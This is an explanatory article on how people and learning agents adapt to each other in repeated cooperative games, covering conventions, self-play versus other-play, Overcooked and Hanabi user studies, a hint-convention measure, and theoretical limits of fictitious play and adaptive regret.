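# Co-adaptation between humans and learning agents in repeated cooperative play

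## What is co-adaptation, and why do two capable partners need it?

Co-adaptation, also called mutual adaptation, occurs when two partners each change their behaviour in response to the other over repeated interaction. The partners can be two people, a person and an animal, or a person and a machine. Van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a blind person and a guide dog in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021). The person learns when to follow the dog and when to direct it, and the dog learns what the person is comfortable with. They communicate most of this through small physical signals.

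Much of the research replaces the dog with a learning agent, which is software, sometimes with a robot body, that adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Such agents can become very good at a task. Even so, a good agent and a good human player need to adapt to each other, and game theory helps to show why.

### Policies, best responses and conventions

In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so nobody gains from a partner's mistake. An episode is one complete play of the game, and a repeated game is a series of episodes with the same partner. A policy is a rule that specifies what a player does in each situation. J(π₁, π₂) is the average score when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. A best response to π₂ is any π₁ that maximizes this score. A policy that is a best response to one partner may be worthless with another.

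A convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating, and it works only if both partners follow it. Driving on the left and driving on the right are both conventions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophical accounts, including those that follow David Lewis's 1969 book *Convention*, share the idea that conventions are "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the rest of the world dictates them. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) applies the idea to learning agents and defines a convention as a joint policy, made up of one policy for each player. It is an equilibrium convention when neither player could score higher by switching policies while the partner's policy stays the same.

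### Two cooks and two counters

Suppose two cooks must pass a plate across one of two counters, once per episode. They choose a counter at the same moment and cannot talk. The team scores 10 if they choose the same counter and 0 otherwise.

| | Second cook goes left | Second cook goes right |
|---|---|---|
| First cook goes left | 10 | 0 |
| First cook goes right | 0 | 10 |

There are two equilibrium conventions, and the rules give no reason to prefer either. Suppose one cook has always worked with a left-counter partner and another has always worked with a right-counter partner. Each is fully competent and scores 10 in every episode with the usual partner, and more practice could not raise that score. Together they score 0 for as long as neither changes. Testing each cook separately would not reveal the problem, because it comes from the mismatch between their conventions.

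Misjudging how a human will play does an agent less harm in a competitive game than in a cooperative one. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small example. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the agent plans for a reward of 3 and gets 7 when the human blunders. In the common-payoff version, the agent aims for 8, but the human takes an unexpected branch and both get 1, the worst possible result. A chess program can therefore beat people without having trained with any, whereas a program that has to cooperate with people can be hurt by their unexpected moves.

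### What self-play does, and what zero-shot coordination tries to repair

Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself. In the two-counter game, let p be the probability that the first copy goes left and q the probability that the second does. The average score is 10[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)], and raising p changes it at the rate 10(2q − 1). That rate is positive whenever the second copy favours the left, so a slight lean to one side grows. The pair stays put only at p = q = ½, where the average score is 5, and even the smallest combined lean moves it away from that point. Training by small improvements then ends at "always left" or "always right", depending on the copies' combined lean at the start.

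If the training is repeated many times from random starts, about half the agents will go left and half right. Each scores a perfect 10 with its own copy. Cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs, gives an average of 5 because half the pairs score 10 and the rest score 0.

Zero-shot coordination is the attempt to do better with a partner never met before. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes designers who build their agents separately, cannot agree on a strategy beforehand, and then have the agents play together once. In the paper's example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score a point if they pull the same one, so random choice earns 0.1 on average. If the payoff of one lever is lowered to 0.9, self-play still settles on one of the nine full-value levers, and strangers who each pick among those nine earn about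 0.11. The sensible choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that a stranger can single out.

Other-play, the method of Hu and colleagues, finds that lever automatically. During training, it randomly relabels the partner's actions and observations in ways that leave the game unchanged. The agent maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings φ, so a convention based on arbitrary labels gives no advantage.

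It cannot help the two cooks, however. The only way to relabel their game is to swap left and right, which turns every match into a mismatch and every mismatch into a match. If the swap applies half the time, the average score is therefore 5 whatever the policies are. Neither counter stands out as the 0.9 lever does. People often break such ties with focal points, which are choices that shared background makes conspicuous, but this strict form of zero-shot coordination rules out shared background. Two strangers with no outside cue can therefore average no more than 5 in a single episode.

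But if the cooks play a second episode, they can adapt to what happened in the first. If the first one fails and one cook moves over while the other stays put, they score 10 in every later episode. Strangers who start at random and adapt this way average a total of 95 points over ten episodes, compared with 50 for strangers who never adapt.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Most experiments use richer games than this. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery gives both players 20 points. The aim is to deliver as many soups as possible within a time limit, which was 400 time steps in their tests.

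Their five kitchens require different things of the cooks. Cramped Room is so tight that the cooks easily bump into each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a part of the job that is quicker from their side. In Coordination Ring, both must travel around a loop. Forced Coordination separates the cooks so that neither can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the efficient plan is to pass onions over a counter instead of carrying them around it, but few people see this at once.

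The two-counter problem appears almost unchanged in Coordination Ring. Self-play agents there usually acted as if all traffic ran in one direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no fixed preference, and Carroll and colleagues saw agents collide with them repeatedly until the person gave way. This is an informal observation rather than a measurement, but it hints that people do the adjusting when they play with an agent that never changes.

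Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players in which you see everyone's cards except your own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *The Hanabi Challenge*, proposed it as a test for AI. The 50 cards come in five colours and ranks 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn a player does one of these:

- gives a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand and uses up one of eight hint tokens;
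- discards a card, which recovers a token;
- plays a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card does not fit.

A perfect game scores 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all its lives scores 0, but many researchers instead count the cards played up to that point, so scores from different papers are not always comparable.

Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to spell out the colour and rank of every card it needs. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. For example, a hint about a single card often means "play this one now". Such a code works only if both partners read it the same way, and separately trained agents invent different codes. In one mismatched pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but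 its partner understood it as "play your second".

Agents trained with a leading self-play method of the time averaged 23.97 points with their own copies and 2.52 in cross-play. Adding other-play raised the cross-play average to 15.32, and also training the agents to predict which cards are playable raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two agents. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The experimenters alternated the order of the agents so that what players learned in the first game wouldn't favor either one. This is good practice for studying first meetings, but the experiment doesn't show how the same pairs would have done by their tenth game.

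### Who adapts

Suppose one of the two cooks is a person and the other is an agent, and they start at different counters. If neither adapts, they score 0 in every episode. If only the person adapts, by switching counters after a miss, the team scores 10 from the second episode on. The team does just as well if only the agent switches, which some designs make easier by keeping the agent's knowledge of the task's rules in a separate module from its knowledge of a partner's conventions. The score doesn't show which partner adapted, but the difference may matter a good deal to the person.

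A pair in which both partners adapt does not always do better than a pair in which only one does, because the outcome depends on how they adapt. If both follow the rule "switch after a miss", they swap counters and miss again every round. If each instead tosses a coin after a miss to decide whether to switch, they will miss once more on average before they match, which is still slower than if one partner stayed put and only the other switched.

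Published studies cover these cases unevenly. Of 50 works that *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reviewed, 23 tested single encounters in which neither partner adapted, 12 had only the human adapting, and 7 had both adapting.

### Where the idea came from, and what people call it

Research on co-adaptation has roots in at least three fields. Multi-agent learning, the study of several learning programs in one environment, supplied self-play, cross-play and the test games. In human-robot interaction, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) traces the first study of mutual adaptation to 2002, when a person and an on-screen character played a game in which they guessed each other's state of mind. The paper reports about one study a year from then until 2017, and rapid growth since.

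The third field is brain-computer interfaces, in which software called a decoder turns brain signals into commands for a cursor or a device. In *The Cybathlon BCI race*, Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues (2018) describe how the work of adapting shifted from the user to the decoder. Early systems had simple decoders, and users trained for long periods to produce signals the decoder could read. Later systems used machine learning to fit the decoder to the user, who trained as little as possible. In co-adaptive systems, both learn. Perdikis and colleagues trained two men with tetraplegia this way for several months, refitting each man's decoder only twice. The men's average times in a virtual race fell from 139 to 117 seconds and from 146 to 118, and one of them won the competition they were training for. The study had only two participants and no control group, so it cannot show how much of the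 gain required learning on both sides.

Early brain-computer interface research also faced the problem of two partners changing at once. *Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* describes one remedy, in which the partners take turns adapting. The decoder stays fixed for about 15 minutes while the user learns, and then the user keeps their behaviour steady for about as long while the software recalibrates.

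Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, showed that under the assumptions of their model, co-adaptation cannot outperform the best possible fixed decoder with a user who learns it optimally. Likewise, in the cooking example, an agent that happened to start on the person's counter would never need to move. Adaptation lets the agent reach the right choice without knowing it in advance. Similarly, Wolpaw (2025), in *Making brain–computer interfaces as reliable as muscles*, reports experimental evidence suggesting that users learn best with decoders that change slowly or rarely.

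Researchers use the terms for co-adaptation inconsistently. Among the 77 studies in their review, which covers work up to January 2024, Kumar and colleagues counted 26 built on "mutual adaptation", 19 on "co-adaptation", 17 on "co-learning", 13 on "mutual learning" and 9 on "co-evolution". Perdikis and colleagues use "co-adaptive" and "mutual learning" as synonyms. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx (2021) proposed a stricter division by timescale and purpose. In their scheme, co-adaptation takes seconds to hours and may not last, co-learning takes hours to weeks, has learning as an explicit goal and produces behaviour that persists, and co-evolution takes weeks to years. A pair that played twenty episodes in an afternoon and returned the next day would therefore change category between sessions. For repeated games, it is more useful to define co-adaptation,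 or mutual adaptation, broadly as each side changing in response to the other, on any timescale.

That condition excludes a fair amount of work that uses the term. Kumar and colleagues searched for studies of two-way adaptation, yet they still found papers on "mutual" adaptation in which only the machine adjusted, including one about a prosthetic hand that learned to recognise its wearer's movements. They classed 69 of 82 papers as two-way, but because they had searched for such studies, the proportion is weak evidence about the field at large.

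## What do people learn when the AI partner never changes?

When the AI partner never changes, only the person can adapt. This is easy in the two-counter game but harder in a kitchen, where the person has to work out the agent's habits while still learning to cook.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested their Overcooked agents with 60 people recruited online. The agents did not learn during the test. Each person worked with one type of agent in all five kitchens, always in the same order. One type had trained by self-play, and another had trained in a population of three agents that played with each other. The third, a human-aware agent, had trained with a program that imitated recorded human play.

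The human-aware agent had done far better than the other two agents when the partner was a simulated person. With real people it was still significantly better on average, but by less. It did better in three kitchens and roughly as well as the best alternative in the other two. Carroll and colleagues guessed that the difference shrank because people worked out how to get good results from the self-play agents, which the simulated person could not do.

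In Cramped Room, for example, the self-play agents always moved right and then down to deliver a soup after picking it up, even when the person was blocking the way in the top right corner. People figured this out and kept clear of the corner. The human-aware agent benefited less from this kind of learning, because people had less need to adjust to it. It also couldn't learn to take advantage of people's flexibility, since the program it had trained with never adapted.

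The guess is plausible, but Carroll and colleagues labelled these observations as speculation and did not measure learning. Their design would have made learning hard to measure. They trained a separate agent for each kitchen, so a person who stayed with "the self-play agent" met a new policy in each kitchen, and a habit learned in one could be wrong in the next. The kitchens also came in a fixed order, which makes it hard to separate the effect of practice from the difficulty of each kitchen.

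Some people seem to have been more interested in the agent than in making soup. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games from their main analysis, and they report that in many of these the person mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps to see where it would fail. Testing a new partner is a reasonable way to learn its habits, but in a short game it leaves time for fewer soups. With those 41 games included, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

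### Controls, game and partner

A person's score may rise over a series of episodes for at least three reasons. They may have learned to control the character better, for example by turning to face the pot before pressing the space bar. They may have learned more about the game, for example that fetching a dish while the soup is cooking saves time. They may also have learned more about their partner, such as which route the agent takes and which pot it uses.

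Better control and understanding of the game help a person play with any partner, but knowing one partner's habits may not help with another and can even hurt. For example, someone who has learned to keep clear of one corner with their first partner may block a new agent that goes around the other side.

Some experiments let people practice the game before measuring how well they play with each agent. Sarkar and colleagues had each person play two games alone in a kitchen before meeting any agents there, then two 40-second rounds with each of four agents, in random order. The user study in *CooT* (2025), a paper on agents that learn to coordinate with new partners, began with an unscored warm-up trial, followed by games with seven different agents in each kitchen. Both designs reduce the effect of clumsy first attempts on the scores, but they leave people very little time to learn any one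 agent's habits.

To measure what people learn about a particular partner, researchers need some people to switch partners. Suppose people deliver 3 soups in their first episode with agent A and 6 in their twentieth. Another group plays nineteen episodes with agent B, then meets A for the first time in the twentieth and delivers 5. If practising with B builds as much general skill as practising with A, two of the first group's three extra soups came from general skill and one came from knowing A. Without the second group, researchers could mistake all three for adaptation to A.

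### Twenty episodes with the same partner

*CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on longer play with a fixed agent. The paper introduces software for running online experiments with people and agents. To demonstrate the software, McDonald and Gonzalez rebuilt Cramped Room and trained an agent there by self-play. Two copies of the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per episode.

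McDonald and Gonzalez recruited 29 people to play with the agent and, separately, 40 people to play in pairs. Each person kept the same partner for all 20 episodes. People playing with the agent first sat in a simulated waiting room, as if the software were looking for another player, and at the end they answered a questionnaire about whether they thought their partner was human. After removing people who were almost entirely inactive or had left the web page, the researchers analysed data from 23 people who played with the agent and 18 human pairs.

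The human pairs improved steadily. When people played with the agent, their scores did not change statistically significantly over the 20 episodes, but they delivered a growing share of the soups themselves.

McDonald and Gonzalez think that people probably kept learning, and that the agent masked their progress because it could do most of the work alone. The results suggest that the teams were not close to the best possible score, since the agent did substantially better with its own copy than with a person. The agent's policy was the same in both cases, so a better partner could have raised the score. But people may never match the copy's speed, and the best score they can reach could be well below 7.5.

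More plausibly, people's work replaced the agent's. The kitchen has one pot, and each soup counts only once. If a person grabs a finished soup just before the agent would have taken it, the person's count goes up by one, the agent's goes down by one, and the total doesn't change. This would produce the pattern that McDonald and Gonzalez found. They also note that people seemed more inclined to deliver soups than to fill the pot. A growing preference for delivering would produce the same pattern, and people could develop it without learning anything about the agent. Delivery counts can't show which explanation is right, because they leave out who fetched the onions, who gave way and who started a joint move.

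Other explanations for the flat scores have nothing to do with masking:

- People may have learned what they needed within the first episode or two.
- With only 23 people, a modest improvement could easily fail to reach significance.
- The bonus was three cents per soup up to a limit of $1.50, or 50 soups. A team that averaged five soups per episode would have reached the limit halfway through, and after that better play earned nothing.

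The contrast with the human pairs is also hard to interpret. In a human pair, both people are learning the controls and the game, while a person paired with an agent is the only learner on the team. Because McDonald and Gonzalez recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random, the groups may also have differed from the start. They present the study as a proof of concept, not a definitive experiment.

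Forced Coordination would be a better test of the masking explanation, because in that kitchen a strong agent can't make up for a weak partner. If people's scores with a fixed agent rose there but stayed flat in Cramped Room, masking would look much more likely. The collisions in Cramped Room also make it hard to detect whether people are learning about strategy.

McDonald and Gonzalez ran a second demonstration with Slime Volleyball, a fast competitive game in which two players keep a ball in the air. After exclusions, 20 people played 30 points against an agent and 11 human pairs played 30 points against each other. Rallies lengthened little or not at all in either group, which McDonald and Gonzalez attributed to the precise timing and unfamiliar physics. Because the game is not cooperative, the results can't show how people learn to work with a partner. They do suggest that people can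 play a fast game for a whole session without getting much better at the controls.

### Measuring what a hint conveys

Hanabi players take turns, so speed and dexterity matter little. Much of the skill is working out what a partner meant by a hint. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) offers a way to detect when hints convey more than their literal content.

The literal failure probability of a play is the probability that the card will fail, given only what the hints literally convey and which cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average literal failure probability over many plays, minus the share of those plays that failed. A positive gap means that players did better than would be expected from the literal information alone.

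In their worked example, hints have shown that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 can be played. The deck has two copies of each colour's 2, 3 and 4, and one copy of its 5. The player can see some of these cards on the stacks, in the partner's hand and in the discard pile, which leaves the following possibilities.

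| Possible card | Copies the player can't see | Fits a stack? |
|---|---|---|
| Red 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Red 3 | 1 | No |
| Red 4 | 1 | No |
| Red 5 | 1 | No |
| Blue 2 | 1 | No |
| Blue 3 | 0 | No |
| Blue 4 | 2 | Yes |
| Blue 5 | 1 | No |

Eight copies remain, and three of them fit. The player's other cards carry no hints in this example, so the eight are equally likely, and the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays like this and 20 failed, the gap between the literal failure probability and the actual failure rate would be 42.5 percentage points.

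Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what the game has revealed, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap is evidence that the partner's choices conveyed something more.

This can happen even when the two players have learned nothing about each other. In one simulation, a simple program that always played the card its partner had just hinted had a gap of 15.5 points, because its partner, also a program, tended to hint playable cards. A larger gap also doesn't always mean better play. Someone who plays only cards that are certain to fit never fails, but has a gap of zero.

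### Three unchanging partners

Fukushima and colleagues applied the measure to 425 games between people on hanab.live, a public website, and to 4,900 simulated games between rule-based agents. They also used 2,035 games from a 2017 study in which 228 people played with one of three rule-based agents, none of which learned from experience. The agent called Outer gives hints that tell the person something new. Intentional chooses each hint to get the person to do a particular thing with the card. Full does the same and also treats the person's hints as signals to play or discard.

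| Who played the card | Average literal failure probability | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with any of the three agents | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | +24.1 |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | +20.2 |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | +6.2 |
| Agents with agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |

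The figure for agents playing with other agents is largely due to cautious play. On 82% of their plays, the card was certain to fit, so a convention could add nothing. The comparison between human-human and human-agent games is also rough, because the games came from different websites and different kinds of players.

The comparison among the three agents is more informative. The difference between Full and Outer also appears within individuals, as 57 of the 69 people who played with both had a larger gap with Full. Fukushima and colleagues do not claim a difference between Full and Intentional, because that result depends on how they weight the participants.

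People took about the same literal risk with all three agents but benefited from it with only two. With Full, the cards people chose failed 14.4% of the time, while the literally safest card in their hand would have failed 22.5% of the time, so they were evidently getting something useful from its hints. With Outer, the chosen cards failed 34.4% of the time and the literally safest card would have failed 35.8% of the time, so people gained almost nothing by taking the extra risk. When a person played a card straight after a hint, the play failed 7.6% of the time with Full and 30.8% with Outer.

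People who had learned that Outer's hints were a poor guide to what to play should have become more careful with that agent, but the averages show no sign of this. People seem instead to have read hints the same way in every game, which happened to suit Full and Intentional. However, the averages cover only cards that people chose to play, and few participants had much chance to learn how the agents differed.

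### Does the gap grow with experience?

The median participant in the human-agent data played two games, and 106 of the 228 played only one. Two people supplied 53% of all the human plays. The software picked an agent at random for each game, so people who came back often got a different partner. Comparing the same person's games with two agents controls for stable differences between people, but as Fukushima and colleagues point out, it does not control for learning or the order in which people met the agents.

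In an appendix, Fukushima and colleagues examine whether the gap changes as players gain experience. Among 20 hanab.live players with at least ten completed games, it rose by an estimated 0.18 points per game (95% interval 0.006 to 0.39). At that rate, ten more games would add less than two points to a gap of about 26. The estimate combines each player's games with all partners, so it doesn't isolate what players learned about any one person. The researchers treat it as descriptive, partly because they included only completed games. They tried a similar model for the ten participants who had played at least ten games with the same agent, but it did not fit reliably and they report no trend.

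The 2017 study used preset decks for participants' first games, so as another check, Fukushima and colleagues calculated the gap separately for those games, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The gap was 14.4 points in the preset games and 16.7 points in the later ones. With Full it rose from 19.4 to 24.8 points, while with Outer it fell from 7.8 to 5.9.

This pattern would fit people gradually learning to trust hints, which helps with Full and not with Outer. But only 122 of the 228 people have later games in the data, the two most frequent players dominate those games, and the decks were different. People who were good at reading hints may also have been more likely to keep playing.

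### Conventions that people bring with them

If people read hints in much the same way whatever the agent, they probably learned to do so before the game began. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, October 2026) looks more closely at these habits. It compares players in the same hanab.live games with five levels of agent trained by off-belief learning. The first level learns to take hints literally. Each higher level trains on the assumption that earlier moves came from the level below, so it can read more into them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5, below the 26.2 points of the human pairs.

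People and the higher-level agents behaved similarly in common situations. Both often played a card as soon as a partner hinted its colour, and the gap for these plays was about 40 points for both. They differed most in what Fukushima and Puphal call indirect reference, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person received a colour hint about one card and immediately played another that had never been hinted. Based on the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. The level 5 agent rarely made such plays.

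The hanab.live community publishes and teaches a system of conventions, including one that matches this pattern, so its players did not have to work it out with each new partner. Their knowledge works with anyone taught the same system, which puts it somewhere between knowledge of the game and knowledge of a partner. Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in a separate collection of 1,858 games, but those games came from the same community, so the results describe only people who have been taught to play this way.

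The gap also changes during a game. It was largest in the middle for people and for agents from level 2 up, peaking at 39.2 points for people and 36.7 for level 5. The level 5 agent showed this rise and fall without learning anything, so the pattern is not by itself evidence of learning. The agent's gap changed because the literal risk of the cards it played changed, while its actual failure rate hardly moved.

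Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the level 5 agents depended on their conventions. When the researchers stopped both partners from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1. The agents often played the card a turn later instead. When they were barred from playing cards known only by colour at any time, the score fell by 5.8 points. Losing one way of using a signal therefore did limited damage as long as another remained, even though the agents did not retrain. A person who can learn might find still more ways around a signal that doesn't work.

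Pairing level 5 with level 1 shows what happens when neither partner can learn. Level 5 keeps playing cards straight after colour hints, although level 1 does not follow the same convention when giving them. These plays fail 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when level 5 plays with a copy of itself. The mixed pair averages 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 scored by two level 1 agents. People who played with Outer faced a similar mismatch, but they could have noticed the lost lives and become more cautious. The data do not track enough people over enough games with one agent to show how many would do so, or how long it would take.

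## Can two partners who both learn be guaranteed to reach agreement?

There is no general guarantee that two partners who both learn will reach agreement. Some pairs of learners are certain to agree eventually, but others never do, even though each partner follows a sensible rule. When both learn, each draws conclusions from behaviour that the other is about to change, a problem that doesn't arise when one partner's behaviour is fixed.

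### The copying cycle

The simplest failure is the endless swap in the two-counter game, where both cooks switch counters after every miss, in effect copying each other's last move.

| Episode | First cook | Second cook | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | 0 |
| 2 | Right | Left | 0 |
| 3 | Left | Right | 0 |
| 4 | Right | Left | 0 |

Each cook's move would have been right if the other had stayed put. *Distributed Computing with Adaptive Heuristics* (2009) proves that the same problem can arise in any game with at least two equilibria in which nobody randomises. Players who keep best-responding to each other's latest moves can cycle indefinitely if nothing controls when each of them moves. Taking turns would end the cooks' cycle, and some early brain-computer interfaces used this solution.

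Inertia also ends the mismatches. Under the rule that *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) analyses, a player best-responds with a fixed probability p in each round and otherwise repeats the last action. After a mismatch, the cooks match in the next episode if exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁). If both switch with probability 0.9, they usually switch together and mismatch again, so they need 5.6 more episodes on average, compared with two for a pair that chooses by coin toss. If one switches with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, they need only 1.2. Once they match, neither has a reason to switch, so agreement is certain in the long run.

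Players can also use their shared history to agree. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed examples in which players treat precedents as focal points. *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games* (2021) studies the simplest case, in which players choose among indistinguishable options until they match. Suppose the kitchen has three counters and the cooks choose different ones in the first episode. The third is then the only counter that neither has tried, so they can match in the second episode by both going there.

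But if only one cook thinks to use the unused counter, while the other tosses a coin between staying and moving to the partner's old place, they are certain to miss each other in the second episode. Each rule works well when both cooks follow it, so the rule for repairing a mismatch is itself a kind of convention.

### Fictitious play

Copiers look only at the last move, whereas a player using fictitious play counts how often the partner has taken each action, treats those frequencies as the chances of the partner's next move, and picks the best response. In *Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Sela and Herreiner (1997) trace this method to a 1951 proposal by Brown. In *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023) think people are more likely to build this kind of empirical model of a partner than to run the learning algorithms that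 theorists usually study. They consider this a reasonable assumption but do not test it.

With longer memories, the two cooks swap once after their first miss. Each has then seen one left and one right, so the counters are tied. If they break the tie at random, they have an even chance of matching. *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (2013) reports that random tie-breaking guarantees eventual coordination in simple cooperative games, and that each success strengthens the beliefs that produced it.

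This remedy works only if ties occur. Suppose the first cook starts with a slight expectation, worth half an observation, that the partner will go left, and the second cook starts with an equally slight expectation that the partner will go right.

| Episode | First cook's count (left, right) | First cook goes | Second cook's count (left, right) | Second cook goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0 | Left | 0, 0.5 | Right |
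| 2 | 0.5, 1 | Right | 1, 0.5 | Left |
| 3 | 1.5, 1 | Left | 1, 1.5 | Right |
| 4 | 1.5, 2 | Right | 2, 1.5 | Left |

The cooks mismatch in every round, and the counts never tie. Each cook comes to believe, correctly, that the other goes left half the time, but this doesn't help either of them predict the next move. Swenson, Kar and Xavier (2015), in *From Weak Learning to Strong Learning in Fictitious Play Type Algorithms*, call this weak learning, meaning that the frequencies approach an equilibrium but the actual play never does. They recount an example by the economist Peyton Young in which players who mismatch in the first round get the lowest possible payoff in every later round.

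Sela and Herreiner prove that players with unlimited memory and random tie-breaking almost surely coordinate in almost every coordination game where each player has two actions. The exceptions include games like the cooks', where both ways of matching give the same payoff. Limited memory can make coordination harder when the players prefer different outcomes. If each cook remembers three episodes and strongly prefers a different counter, both can choose their own preferred counter for three episodes, switch to the other's in the fourth, and then repeat the cycle.

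Foster and Young (1996), in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, built larger games with the same problem. In one, two groups of academics want to agree on one version of a doctrine but prefer different versions. Their first three disagreements last 2, 14 and 74 rounds, and each later one is about five times as long as the one before.

Foster and Young attribute the failure of fictitious play to coordinate to its having too little randomness to escape a bad path and giving too much weight to the distant past. Shortening the memory alone is not enough. But if each player looks at a random sample of no more than half of the most recent rounds, the players eventually coordinate with probability one. Foster and Young conjecture that a learning rule needs both randomness and some way of forgetting to succeed in every coordination game.

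### Why changing course gets costlier

The weight of past episodes also makes a convention slow to change. If a cook goes left for n episodes and then switches to the right, a partner using fictitious play will have counted as many rights as lefts only after n more episodes, so the partner may not follow until the episode after that.

Suppose a match on the right pays 12 points instead of 10, and the cooks discover this after 60 episodes on the left. If one of them moves right and stays there, the partner is certain to follow only after 51 misses, when 12 × 51 exceeds 10 × 60. The pair loses 510 points to those misses and needs 255 episodes at the better counter to recover them. If they had switched after six episodes, they would have missed at most six times and recovered the loss within 30 episodes. A person would probably switch much sooner, since few people weigh last week's episode as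 heavily as the one they just played.

The delay also makes it hard for a learner to test a new approach. After 60 episodes on the left, a ten-episode trial of the right counter would score zero, even though the right counter is better in the long run.

### Two ways to measure regret

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved a general theorem about this difficulty. Their learner, Alice, plays a matrix game forever with a partner, Bob. She knows the payoffs but not Bob's strategy. They compare her long-run average payoff with what she would have earned from the best of a set of alternative strategies, called experts. An expert can be as simple as "always go left".

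External regret, the more common measure, is how much more Alice would have earned by following the best expert if Bob's actions had stayed the same. Adaptive regret is how much more she would have earned by following the expert from the start, with Bob responding to her new behaviour.

The difference can be large. Suppose Bob copies Alice's last move, and she alternates between left and right so that they never match. Bob's moves alternate too, so "always left" would have matched half of them, and her external regret is 5 points per episode. But if she had actually gone left every time, Bob would have matched her in every episode after the first, so her adaptive regret is 10.

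Adaptive regret is the right measure when Alice's partner responds to her, but she cannot always avoid it. Loftin and Oliehoek illustrate this with the following game.

| | Bob plays b1 | Bob plays b2 | Bob plays b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice plays a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Alice plays a2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Bob may be playing either of two "grim trigger" strategies. In one, he plays b1 as long as Alice plays a1, but if she ever plays a2, he switches to the safe action b3 for good. In the other, he plays b2 as long as she plays a2, but switches to b3 for good if she ever plays a1. Alice could average a payoff of 2 against either strategy if she knew which one she faced. But she has to move before she can find out, and a wrong first move leaves her with a payoff of 1 forever. The best average she can guarantee is 3/2, by tossing a coin before her first move to choose between a1 and a2 and then playing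 that action every time.

Loftin and Oliehoek think a partner might well retreat to a safe strategy after early disappointments, even though grim triggers seem out of place in a cooperative game. A person who collides with an agent a few times and decides to cook alone from then on would have much the same effect as a grim trigger.

### Partners who always forgive

Loftin and Oliehoek define two kinds of forgiving partner to examine whether Alice could succeed if Bob never held a mistake against her. A flexible Bob lets Alice evaluate any expert in a trial of fixed length. If she follows the expert for that many rounds, her average payoff comes close to the expert's long-run value, whatever she did before. An earlier method, the strategic experts algorithm, guarantees no adaptive regret with such a partner. A Bob who uses fictitious play is not flexible, because the trial has to grow with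 the length of the history.

If Bob is open-ended, each expert has a definite long-run payoff, which Alice gets if she commits to that expert forever, again regardless of the past. She can recover from any mistake, but Bob may take any length of time to adapt. In fully cooperative games with finitely many actions, fictitious play is open-ended with respect to experts that always take the same action.

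The main theorem concerns open-ended partners. For every N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions per player, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a finite set of experts in which no learning algorithm is safe. Whatever algorithm Alice uses, some open-ended Bob leaves her with an adaptive regret of at least

½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ is any positive number smaller than (N − 2)/N.

The game is the cooks' problem with N counters, where a match scores 1 and a miss scores 0. If δ is negligible, the minimum regret is about 0.06 for three counters and 0.32 for ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows. So with ten counters, Alice could score 1 per round with the right commitment, but she averages at most 0.68 against the Bob who is worst for her. With two counters the formula gives zero, so the theorem does not cover the original pair of cooks.

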